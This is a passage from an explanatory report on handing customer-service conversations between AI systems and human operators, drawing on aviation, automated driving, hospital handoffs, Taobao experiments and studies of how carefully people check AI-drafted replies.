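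The first officer understood anyway, and relaxed his grip on the sidestick without letting go. But the flight recorder showed that both pilots were steering for about 12 seconds, the captain raising the nose while the first officer alternated between neutral and nose-down. The first officer wasn't aware that he was steering. The two sidesticks have no mechanical link, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing, and the computers added their inputs together. The A320 cleared the other aircraft, but the report warned that the same conflict could have endangered the manoeuvre in other circumstances.

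An operator and an AI can't physically feel each other's actions either, so the software has to make the exchange explicit. It can offer the chat, register the operator's acceptance, and then confirm on the operator's screen that it has blocked the AI's replies. Checking who owns the chat before each message goes out is the equivalent of looking at the controls.

The cockpit exchange has no step for a third party. Passengers don't need one, because nothing they do depends on who is flying. In a chat, the customer writes the next message, and may write it differently to a person who has just promised a refund than to software that hasn't. An operator and an AI can therefore complete all three steps correctly and still leave the customer confused. Gnewuch and colleagues tested telling customers in real chats that a human was involved, not an exchange between the operator and the AI, so applying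 the three steps to that exchange is still an analogy.

### How much warning does a person need?

Cars that drive themselves for part of a journey must sometimes ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes. The studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 average take-over times, measured from the warning or the hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

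Some of the spread came from what the driver was doing and how the warning arrived. The analysis compared conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Sound alert, compared with a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
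| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |

The results for closed eyes and sound alerts each rest on five or fewer studies. Drivers who have more time use it to check the mirrors or sit properly, so the last row doesn't mean that extra time harms them. Take-over time partly measures how rushed drivers are, and the slowest average came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown.

These averages are a poor basis for setting a deadline. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions happen among those outliers. The analysis measured how fast people took over, which is different from how well they drove afterwards. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars.

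More recently, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and argued against a fixed deadline, because they found that take-over time varies too much between drivers and situations. Drivers given too little time react abruptly, while those given far too much may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in each situation and add a buffer, though they say the idea needs further research.

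The law still has to set a minimum time for the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. When such a system asks the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before starting its own emergency stop, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. Within 4 seconds of the request, the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The system may begin the manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop the car safely if the driver never responds. The regulation also requires the car to carry a data recorder.

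None of these times applies to a chat, where an operator mostly needs time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word transcript takes two and a half minutes. If the operator has to finish replies in three other chats before reading it, at a minute each, the customer waits five and a half minutes before the operator starts typing. With a 100-word transcript and no other chats, the wait would be 25 seconds. No fixed allowance would suit both cases, so a company could adapt Liang and colleagues' proposal by estimating the operator's reading time and current workload and adding a buffer. It would have to test the estimate with its own operators.

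The regulation's other requirement is easier to apply to a conversation. A car must keep driving until the human takes over, and it must be able to stop safely if the human never does. Likewise, the AI in a chat should keep handling the conversation while it waits for an operator. If no operator accepts, it can book a callback and stop, without promising a refund. Stopping a chat is also safer than stopping a car, which may end up in a motorway lane, but a patient with an urgent symptom can't just wait for a callback.

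### The hospital shift change

When hospital doctors change shifts, the outgoing doctor gives the incoming one an account of each patient, similar to what an operator receives at a takeover. I-PASS, a method for structuring that account, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

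Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested the I-PASS handoff programme in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study covered 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospital training programmes in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months before introducing I-PASS and six months afterwards. Nurses searched the patients' records for possible errors, which doctors then classified without knowing which period each case came from.

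Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken handoff took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

The study didn't include hospitals that carried on as usual, so something else could have caused part of the fall. The result is more believable because harm unrelated to errors barely changed, as one would expect if the programme prevented mistakes and the patients were about as ill as before. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign, so the improvement can't all be credited to the five-letter mnemonic.

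Later studies support I-PASS, but the evidence that it helps patients is weaker. In *Implementation of the I-PASS Handoff Program in Diverse Clinical Environments* (2023), Starmer and colleagues followed 32 hospitals, including adult wards, and found that handoff-related adverse events fell by 47%. However, staff reported these events themselves, which is less reliable than a blinded search of the records. In *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit* (2018), Parent and colleagues reported a randomised trial of an adapted version in eight intensive care units. Poor handoffs left doctors unprepared less often, but patients' length of stay and time on ventilators didn't change.

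For the phone bill dispute, an I-PASS handoff from the AI to the operator might look like this:

| Part | Phone bill example |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Not urgent, but the customer disputes a promise |
| Patient summary | The bill rose by €18 a month for three months; the AI answered that a discount had ended |
| Action list | Look for a record of the promise; work out the refund |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | If there is no record, ask the customer who made the promise and when |
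| Synthesis by receiver | The operator repeats the problem and asks whether that is right |

The first four parts would improve on a free-text summary, because an empty row shows the operator that something is missing, but the AI may still fill the rows incorrectly. The I-PASS studies tested doctors briefing other doctors, and an outgoing doctor can answer questions about what they saw and why they were worried. An AI's answers may only repeat any mistake in its summary.

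The fifth part may work better in a chat than in a hospital. Many shift handoffs take place away from the patient, so the incoming doctor repeats the account to a colleague who may have made the original mistake. An operator can check the account with the customer instead, as in the opening message suggested earlier for the phone bill dispute. The hospital studies can't show whether that reduces errors in mixed conversations.

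## Can a human takeover repair what the AI got wrong?

A human can often repair an AI's failure, but the best evidence suggests that this works much better when the AI couldn't solve the problem than when the customer is already frustrated. That evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' August 2024 study of supervised AI on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace.

### The Taobao experiment

Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups using their employee IDs. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the AI on standard problems and handled all their other chats themselves. The 345 in the control group handled every chat alone. Neither group had the AI for the first two weeks of August. The treatment group then used it for 17 days, and the researchers compared how much each group's results changed. The two groups had 680,676 chats over the month.

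The researchers measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, and how the customer rated the chat from 1 to 5. The average chat lasted just under eight minutes, and 43% of chats were followed by a repeat contact. Customers rated only 17% of chats, giving an average of 3.57.

Across all chats, the AI made service about 3% faster, with no clear change in repeat contacts or ratings. But ratings fell by 0.412 points in the chats the AI was allowed to attempt and rose by 0.091 points in those that workers still handled alone. Duration fell by about 15% in the chats the AI was allowed to attempt.

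It is less clear whether the AI solved as many problems as humans did. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points in the chats the AI could attempt, but the rise was not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and significant.

### Results for each kind of takeover

Workers took over nearly two-thirds of the chats that the AI attempted. Two monitoring programs could trigger a takeover. One checked for requests beyond the AI's abilities (a technical escalation), and the other checked for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted who was answering (an emotional escalation). Workers could also step in before either program raised an alert.

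To judge each kind of takeover, the researchers paired every chat in the AI group with a similar one that a control worker had handled alone. They matched chats on traits such as the type of problem, the worker's past ratings, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. The table shows how the AI chats differed from their human-only matches.

| What happened in the AI chat | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
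|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.928 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 points |
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 points |

Wang and colleagues give the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and 64.6%. These are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when small, so the table shows converted figures. A difference of 0.408, for example, means a chat lasted e^0.408 = 1.50 times as long.

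The human repaired the failure after a technical escalation, but it took extra time. After an emotional escalation, customers waited even longer, gave much lower ratings and came back more often.

However, failed takeovers explain only a small part of the fall in ratings. Weighting the four rating changes by their share of chats gives a fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the randomised comparison. About two-thirds of it comes from chats that the AI finished alone, and less than a fifth from emotional escalations. Customers in the AI-only chats didn't come back more often, so Wang and colleagues think they disliked how the AI communicated rather than its solutions.

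### Why were frustrated customers harder to win back?

Wang and colleagues point to late timing and reduced effort. Emotional alarms tended to go off late in a chat, when frustration had already built up, while technical alarms and workers' own decisions to step in came much earlier. Workers who arrived late seemed to try less hard. They averaged 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and took the initiative in 44% of chats instead of 57%. The researchers connect this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail.

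There is good evidence that these takeovers came late. Workers handled 43% of the exchanges in conversations with emotional escalations and 65% in those with technical ones. Combined with the average number of exchanges workers handled, these shares imply that customers went through roughly seven exchanges with the AI before an emotional takeover, but only about three before a technical one.

The evidence on effort is weaker. Workers showed about as much empathy after emotional escalations as after technical ones, and replied only about a second more slowly. The 302 workers handled 972 emotional escalations in 17 days, or about three each. That gave them little chance to learn helplessness from the AI's failures, though they had certainly dealt with angry customers before.

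Pay may also have mattered. For most chats, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a bonus that depended on quality. For chats that the AI could attempt, the company paid by volume, and Wang and colleagues mention no quality bonus. If there was none, a worker who spent ten extra minutes calming a customer earned nothing for it.

Timing and effort alone don't seem to explain ratings after a takeover. When workers took over on their own initiative, they did so early and put in about as much effort as in technical escalations, but ratings held up less well, falling by half a point. Workers may have stepped in when they saw that a customer was already annoyed.

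Ratings also fell less in these takeovers than in emotional escalations (0.524 points versus 0.928), but that difference could be due to chance. Each estimate rests on fewer than 450 rated chats, including the human-only matches. The difference in repeat contacts is large enough that it is probably not due to chance. The evidence for stepping in early is therefore stronger on solving the problem than on customer satisfaction.

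A more basic problem is that Alibaba randomised workers, not kinds of escalation. Every customer in the emotional group had, by definition, shown signs of frustration or doubt. The customers matched with them, who dealt only with humans, sent similar first messages, but many may have stayed calm throughout. The comparison probably overstates how much anger the AI and the takeover caused, because some customers would have become angry whoever answered them.

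This selection favours the AI in the chats it finished alone, because those went smoothly enough not to set off an alarm. Their ratings were still 0.858 points lower than those of the matched human-only chats, so this drop is harder to attribute to selection than the one after emotional escalations.

A better test of timing would randomise when the alarm brings in a human. Some frustrated customers would get one at the first sign of annoyance and others a few exchanges later, so any difference in outcomes would come from the delay.

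### What did customers know?

Wang and colleagues don't say whether Taobao told customers that an AI was answering or that a human had taken over. In an example transcript, a customer who had paid 653 complained of getting only 598 back. The AI replied that there was no issue with the refund. A worker then took over, found a service fee that had not been refunded, and returned the rest. The worker's first message included no introduction. It addressed the customer as "dear", as the AI had, and asked them to wait during a check. The customer may have seen a notice elsewhere on the screen that the transcript doesn't show.

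This matters because customers gave one rating to the whole chat. A customer who didn't know about the change might think a single employee had denied the mistake and then found it, so the human would share the blame for the AI's answer. A customer who did know might give a lower rating out of dislike for AI, however good the answers were. The 0.858-point fall in chats the AI finished alone could therefore reflect its messages, customers' feelings about AI, or both. Some customers evidently had suspicions, since doubt about who was answering could set off the emotional alarm.

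Repeat contacts are less open to this problem, because a customer whose refund has arrived has little reason to write again, whoever arranged it.

### Do earlier takeovers work better?

Cleaner evidence on what a takeover can repair comes from debt collection, though there the handoff happens between phone calls rather than within one conversation. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for four days and then to humans, and others to humans throughout. Everyone in the AI group who still owed money moved to a human on the same day, so anger didn't determine who got a takeover.

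By the last day of AI calls, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount from the AI group. Human callers then took over and reduced the gap to 2 points within five days and to 0.8 points by day 30, but it was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers who had started with the AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

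A poor first call from a human didn't have the same lasting effect. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend, or from an inexperienced caller, also repaid less at first, but those gaps soon closed. Choi and colleagues caution that even these human callers were much more effective than the AI, so an equally ineffective human might have done the same lasting damage. The study also used an AI that followed scripts in an obviously synthetic voice, and its borrowers fell behind on their payments in 2021 and 2022.

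Two other debt collection experiments suggest that contact with an AI needn't do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI callers collected 49% to 94% more than human staff when the company told them to show emotions that suited the borrower. When the instructions were unsuitable, the AI did worse than humans because it followed them rigidly. The borrowers didn't know they were talking to an AI, which may partly explain why these results differ from Choi and colleagues'. The experiments compared AI with humans but didn't test a takeover.

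Offering a human early can also backfire. QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury* describes research in which mentioning a human only after a chatbot had failed made customers more likely to react emotionally, which can lead to aggression. But customers who felt highly involved in the service reacted worse when the offer came early. The researchers suggest that these customers may place more value on building a relationship.

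People also dislike being transferred, even when it saves them time. Suppose a chatbot takes one minute and fails 40% of the time, and the customers it fails then wait eight minutes for a human. The average is 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.2 minutes, which is better than waiting six minutes to start with a human. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) found in paid online experiments that people chose such two-stage services less often than they would have if they only wanted to save time. They avoided them even when they weren't told that one option was a chatbot, partly because of the risk of a long wait and partly because of the transfer itself.

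Kagan and colleagues recommend a shorter wait for customers the chatbot has failed. Taobao's customers had something close to this, because each already had an assigned worker, and workers took about 20 seconds on average to answer a message after a takeover. A takeover could go worse than it did on Taobao in a service where AI answers first and the queue for a human is long.

Having to explain the problem again makes a handoff worse for the customer. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) distinguishes a warm transfer, in which the first agent stays to help with the change, from a cold transfer, which moves the customer to the next channel without any context. It describes cold transfers as more common and strongly disliked. A takeover on Taobao was closer to a warm transfer, since the assigned worker could already watch the chat. The experiment therefore can't show how much ratings fall when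 an operator asks the customer to explain the whole problem again.

Wang and colleagues also did not separate out takeovers that customers had asked for. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner. In it, 87% said companies that use generative AI for support must offer a way to reach a human, although half also said that such AI makes service easier. The survey does not show whether using that option leaves customers better off.

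### Would a newer AI change the results?

The AI in the Taobao experiment dates from May 2024, and current models are far more capable. They should need help with fewer technical problems, which accounted for most of Taobao's takeovers. If so, frustrated customers would make up a larger share of the remaining takeovers, and human takeovers could look less successful on average even as the service improved.

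Newer models still misjudge when to hand over. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 of them with simulated customers, including cases where the AI could pass the conversation to a manager. In these cases, 3.8% of conversations with a neutral customer ended in a handoff, compared with 31.2% for one type of customer who kept talking after the company's decision. Graders judged 152 of the 179 handoffs with this second type to be wrong. In one case, 17 of the 20 models passed the customer to a manager, while the other three followed company policy by answering the question from information they already had and closing the case.

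This complicates the advice to step in early. An alarm that treats every further question as a sign of trouble would catch more frustrated customers in time, but it would also transfer many others unnecessarily. In the phone bill example, the customer's objection about December justifies a takeover, but a follow-up question about when the next bill is due wouldn't.

### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles?

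A company that uses supervised AI can have some workers specialize in supervising it full time, or have every worker both supervise it and handle ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues expect specialists to notice frustration sooner and step in more willingly. But specialists may lose touch with ordinary customer problems, similar to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

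The specialists who take over may also burn out. "They will need to deal with negative customer emotions all the time," Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, said in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. She recommends giving them extra training, incentives and recognition. But emotional escalations made up only about one in eight takeovers on Taobao, so specialists there probably spent much of their time on technical problems. Their work would become more draining if better AI left them mainly with angry customers.

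The experiment measured only the mixed role. Unexpectedly, when the AI did part of the work, workers switched away less often from the chats they handled alone and spent about six seconds less away from each one. The researchers think this extra attention made those chats slightly faster and raised their ratings.

The benefit per chat was small but applied to about 94% of chats, while the much larger fall in ratings applied to the other 6%. If both effects stayed the same size, the losses would outweigh the gains once the AI attempted more than about 18% of chats. The effects would probably change, because a better AI should lower ratings less per chat, and workers with more AI chats to watch might have less attention for their own.

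No group of specialists took part, so the claim that specialists would rescue more chats is untested. Meanwhile, a company with mixed roles can try the cheaper options of an alarm that detects frustration earlier, as Wang and colleagues suggest, and a quality bonus for the chats that workers take over.

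## When AI drafts and a human sends, how carefully is the draft checked?

When the AI drafts replies, nothing it writes reaches the customer until an operator sends it. This protects the customer only if the operator notices when a draft is wrong. In a simulation with planted mistakes, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Careful checking also affects who is responsible for a mistake, and some disclosure laws make exceptions for drafts that a human has reviewed.

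### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Such human-computer teams became known as centaurs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

The word "centaur" has spread to other kinds of work. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use it for hybrids of human intuition and formal analysis, and argue that AI development in many fields should focus on them. They also say that misleading human intuition could make the hybrid worse than the AI alone. The result depends largely on whether the human knows something the AI doesn't, as an operator often does.

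In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. About half of the consultants worked on new product ideas, which suited the AI. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. The other half worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. On this problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it.

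The researchers saw two successful ways of working with the AI. Centaurs divided the work, giving some parts to the AI and keeping others. Cyborgs went back and forth with the AI throughout the task.

Several of the same researchers later analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between 244 consultants and GPT-4 (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*). They classed 60% of the consultants as cyborgs, 14% as centaurs and 27% as self-automators, a less successful group who handed the AI the whole task and accepted its work with few or no changes. According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of the self-automators changed nothing. That is about 12% of all the consultants, who knew that someone would evaluate their work.

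Centaurs recommended the right answer most often. Cyborgs sometimes asked the AI to check its own work and were convinced when it confidently defended a wrong answer. But the consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may already have been better at the task.

In the phone bill example, a centaur would look up the account, decide on a €54 refund, and ask the AI to write the message. A cyborg would ask the AI why it had offered €18, point out that the customer had overpaid for three months, and request a new draft. A self-automator would send the €18 draft.

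Customer service software often makes it easiest to send the draft unchanged, as a self-automator would. In the drafting tool that Alibaba tested on Taobao, a worker could send a draft with one click but had to copy it into the chat box to edit it. The drafts also contained a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, which a centaur would want to work out without the AI.

### Faster replies, but not more solved problems

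Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised experiment with this tool among 5,940 Taobao workers with less than a year's experience. Of these, 2,895 received AI drafts for four weeks in January and February 2024. The drafts appeared only in the opening stage of each chat, when the worker was identifying the problem and proposing a solution. Together the two groups handled about 2.56 million chats.

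Workers with access to the drafts identified the customer's problem about 8% faster, which saved roughly three seconds. Whole chats became about 1% shorter, and ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change.

These averages include many chats in which workers didn't use the draft. In the rating data, access raised the share of chats with a used draft by 22.8 percentage points. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of using drafts in every chat as 0.042/0.228, or about 0.184 rating points. This assumes that an unused draft has no effect, which is supported by the finding that results didn't clearly change for workers who had access but never used a draft.

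Ni and colleagues say the rate of repeat contacts didn't change because the assistant gave workers no new powers. A worker could explain the refund rules more quickly and politely, but the rules stayed the same.

*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long experiment in which Zhang and Narayandas found something similar across 138 operators and more than 250,000 conversations. Operators who received suggested replies answered 22% faster, and their messages scored higher on empathy, information and solutions. Mood improved noticeably among customers who wanted to cancel a subscription but barely among those with repeat complaints, because their problems came from faults that messages couldn't fix, such as recurring delivery failures.

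In that experiment, customers who had just come from a chatbot suspected that the bot was still replying when the operator answered very quickly. A longer delay improved these customers' mood.

An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) looked at technical support for businesses, where conversations are longer and more complex. As Ni and colleagues summarise it, an assistant based on a GPT model helped operators resolve more problems per hour without changing service quality on average. Less skilled and less experienced operators gained most, perhaps because the assistant passed on the habits of better ones. Zhang and Narayandas also found the largest gains among newcomers, and estimated that suggestions would cut a brand-new operator's response time by about 70%.

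### Why did the best workers get worse?

Ni and colleagues sorted Taobao workers into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment. Access to drafts raised ratings by 0.812 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.283 points in the highest, where repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points.

The top fifth of performers used drafts in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth, so careless acceptance doesn't seem to be the cause. Slow checking isn't the cause either, since the top fifth took an average of 6.4 seconds to accept or reject a draft and the lowest fifth took 7.7.

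Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted routines that already worked well. Top performers who used the drafts appeared to spend longer in their other chats before returning. They also replied more slowly late in the conversation, after the drafts had stopped. The evidence for the longer absences is fairly weak, and the researchers call their explanation suggestive.

Chance, rather than AI, may explain part of the pattern. Workers whose ratings are very low or very high one month through luck tend to move back towards the average. Comparing each fifth with the same fifth of the control group would remove this drift. But the published regressions list no separate time trend for each fifth, and the estimated gain for the lowest fifth is almost the same as those workers' raw improvement of 0.797 points. The rise in repeat contacts among top performers is harder to explain this way, because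 the researchers didn't sort workers by repeat contacts.

### Used, edited or ignored

Operators leave most drafts unused. The Taobao figures are the most detailed because they separate drafts that workers sent unchanged from those they edited. The medical figures in the next table come from *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), except the New York figure, which comes from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

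| Setting | Share used | Sent with little or no editing |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao, 543,651 chats | 21.5% | 17.1% unchanged |
| Clinics in four specialties | 17.5%, later 35.8% | 2.6% with minimal or no edits |
| Primary and specialty care, 21,323 drafts | 12% | Not given |
| Primary care and gastroenterology, 9,621 drafts | 20% | Not given |
| New York health system, 75 staff | 19.4% | Not given |

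On Taobao, workers sent the AI's draft unchanged in 17.1% of chats, edited it in 4.4%, and didn't use it in the remaining 78.5%. So when they used a draft, they sent it unchanged about four times out of five. Some workers (17.9%) never used a draft, while 6.2% used one in every chat. Over the four weeks, workers sent more and more drafts unchanged, while the share they edited stayed about the same.

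Doctors and nurses seem to edit far more. In a study of 10,679 replies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, access to drafts made doctors spend longer reading and write longer replies, but didn't change how long they took to reply. In the examples, they kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance. Patients' messages are probably harder to answer with a standard reply than refund questions, and doctors usually aren't handling several live chats at once.

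A low rate of use doesn't prove that people are rejecting bad drafts. In New York, the software wrote a draft for every message, but 80% of messages received no response. A worker on Taobao might also have learned something from a draft but typed a different reply, which the company would have counted as not using the draft.

The Taobao data contain one clue about how well workers checked drafts. At the end of each chat, the worker recorded what kind of problem the customer had. Workers used 22.8% of drafts whose diagnosis matched that category and 19.1% of those whose diagnosis didn't. If they had filtered out wrong drafts well, the gap should have been much larger.

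The comparison is rough because the researchers inferred each draft's diagnosis from keywords and usually counted harmless openings, such as "How may I help you?", as mismatches. But workers had little time to check anything. At 240 words a minute, a worker can read 28 words in seven seconds, which is enough for a two-line draft but not for a customer's order history that the worker hadn't already read.

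### Planted mistakes

The best way to measure checking is to give people drafts that contain known errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 primary care doctors, in a study summarised by PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each doctor could edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

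On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor dealt with all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The study was a small simulation with fictitious patients. Doctors might take more care when a real person could get hurt, but they might also be busier. No group wrote replies from scratch, so the study can't show whether drafts led to more errors than doctors would have made alone.

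Drafts from better models should contain fewer mistakes, but they still need checking. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and evaluated replies drafted by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. The drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

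*For the record*, a review of software that turns spoken medical visits into written notes, says that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what isn't there. For example, a draft that tells a patient to take a painkiller can be correct in every word and still leave out a warning that this patient needs.

Human checking can work well, though. The same review cites a finding that checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctor who checks such a note was at the visit and remembers what the patient said. A misheard word may also look odd, while a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly.

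In a larger experiment on which errors people catch, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, so they controlled every mistake. Each participant checked ten figures, and the researchers measured accuracy on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

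| Type of mistake | How often participants corrected it |
|---|---|
| Slip in the digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants were good at comparing a number with the table beside it, but they did badly when they had to understand the rules to see the error, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

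The mistake in the AI's draft of message 5 is closer to the kind that is hard to spot. An operator who compared the draft with the latest bill would find €18 in both, and only someone who knew that the refund should cover all three months would notice the mistake. A typing error such as €81 would have been easier to spot.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A person may accept a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Unlike the operators Bainbridge described, who only watch, a person reviewing drafts has something to read every time, but starts from an answer that already looks finished.

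Beck and colleagues explain the bias with ideas from survey research, where one person often checks codes that another has assigned. To save mental effort, people use shortcuts instead of judging each case afresh. They trust a source they like, and they expect a system's output to follow some logic, so they look less carefully for random errors.

In the experiment, participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones, who were more accurate overall. Getting three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make people more careful with the rest, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate 10%, although the bonus was only £0.75.

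The sceptical participants also rejected more correct suggestions. An operator who distrusts every draft will catch more errors but waste time rewriting good replies, which removes much of the reason for having drafts.

The bias may grow as models improve. Dell'Acqua (2022), cited by Ni and colleagues, found that recruiters often put in less effort when the AI was better. Customers can still be much better off with a better AI, even if operators almost stop checking. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them are wrong, and operators catch a third of those, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study did. About 33 errors reach customers. If a better AI gets only 10 drafts wrong and complacent operators catch just one, 9 errors reach customers.

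However, the company is now paying people to read 1,000 drafts to make one correction. That may be worthwhile if the mistake would have hurt a patient, but probably not if it would have cost someone €3. In the second case, it might do better to let the AI answer routine questions alone and give operators more time for drafts where an error would be serious.

### Would warnings, delays or explanations help?

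*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found that showing people an AI's reasoning can make them less likely to catch its mistakes, although an operator who can see how the AI reached €18 might spot the missing months. In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers and judged candidates with advice from an AI. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

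In the first 20 rounds, participants had the same information as the AI, namely each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, they also received a score for how well each candidate's personality fitted the job. The researchers told them plainly that the AI didn't have this score, which counted more than either education or experience in determining the right answer.

When participants had the extra score, those who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw a short version of the reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long one. The reasoning made people use their own knowledge less. The extra score raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the long one.

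Showing the AI's reasoning did little harm in the first half, when the AI knew everything the participants knew. Agreement also rose slightly, and accuracy improved a little because the AI was usually the better judge. This suggests that showing reasoning is riskiest when the operator knows something the AI doesn't. If the operator has found a colleague's note promising the discount until December, a tidy explanation of why the discount ended could make the note seem less important than it is.

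These were online participants doing an artificial task with no feedback, so trained operators might respond differently. The experiment had two features that people often recommend as safeguards. Participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and a timer blocked the decision buttons for five seconds. Displayed reasoning could still increase reliance on the AI with both in place, but because every group had both, the results can't show whether they helped.

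The case for warnings rests mostly on reasoning so far. An MIT Sloan article on the consultant study suggests showing the AI's uncertainty or requiring people to answer a few questions before they start working with it, but the study didn't test either idea. A warning would probably work better if it appeared only on doubtful drafts, because operators who see the same caution on every reply have little reason to keep reading it. That would require a reliable confidence score, which is as hard to get here as it is when deciding when the AI should hand over.

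The effort it takes to disagree may matter more. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants let more wrong figures through but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. On Taobao, sending a draft took one click and editing it took several steps, which also discouraged workers from making corrections.

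A company could reverse this for the details that matter most. The software could leave the refund amount blank in the draft for the operator to fill in after looking at the account. The AI would then choose the words, and the human would decide how much to pay. This would take longer, and an operator in a hurry could still get €18 by copying the figure from the latest bill.

### Why the amount of editing doesn't measure care

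A common measure of how much people contribute to AI drafts is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, studies of medical drafts commonly use it along with message length. It measures how much of the text changed, which helps show whether drafts save typing.

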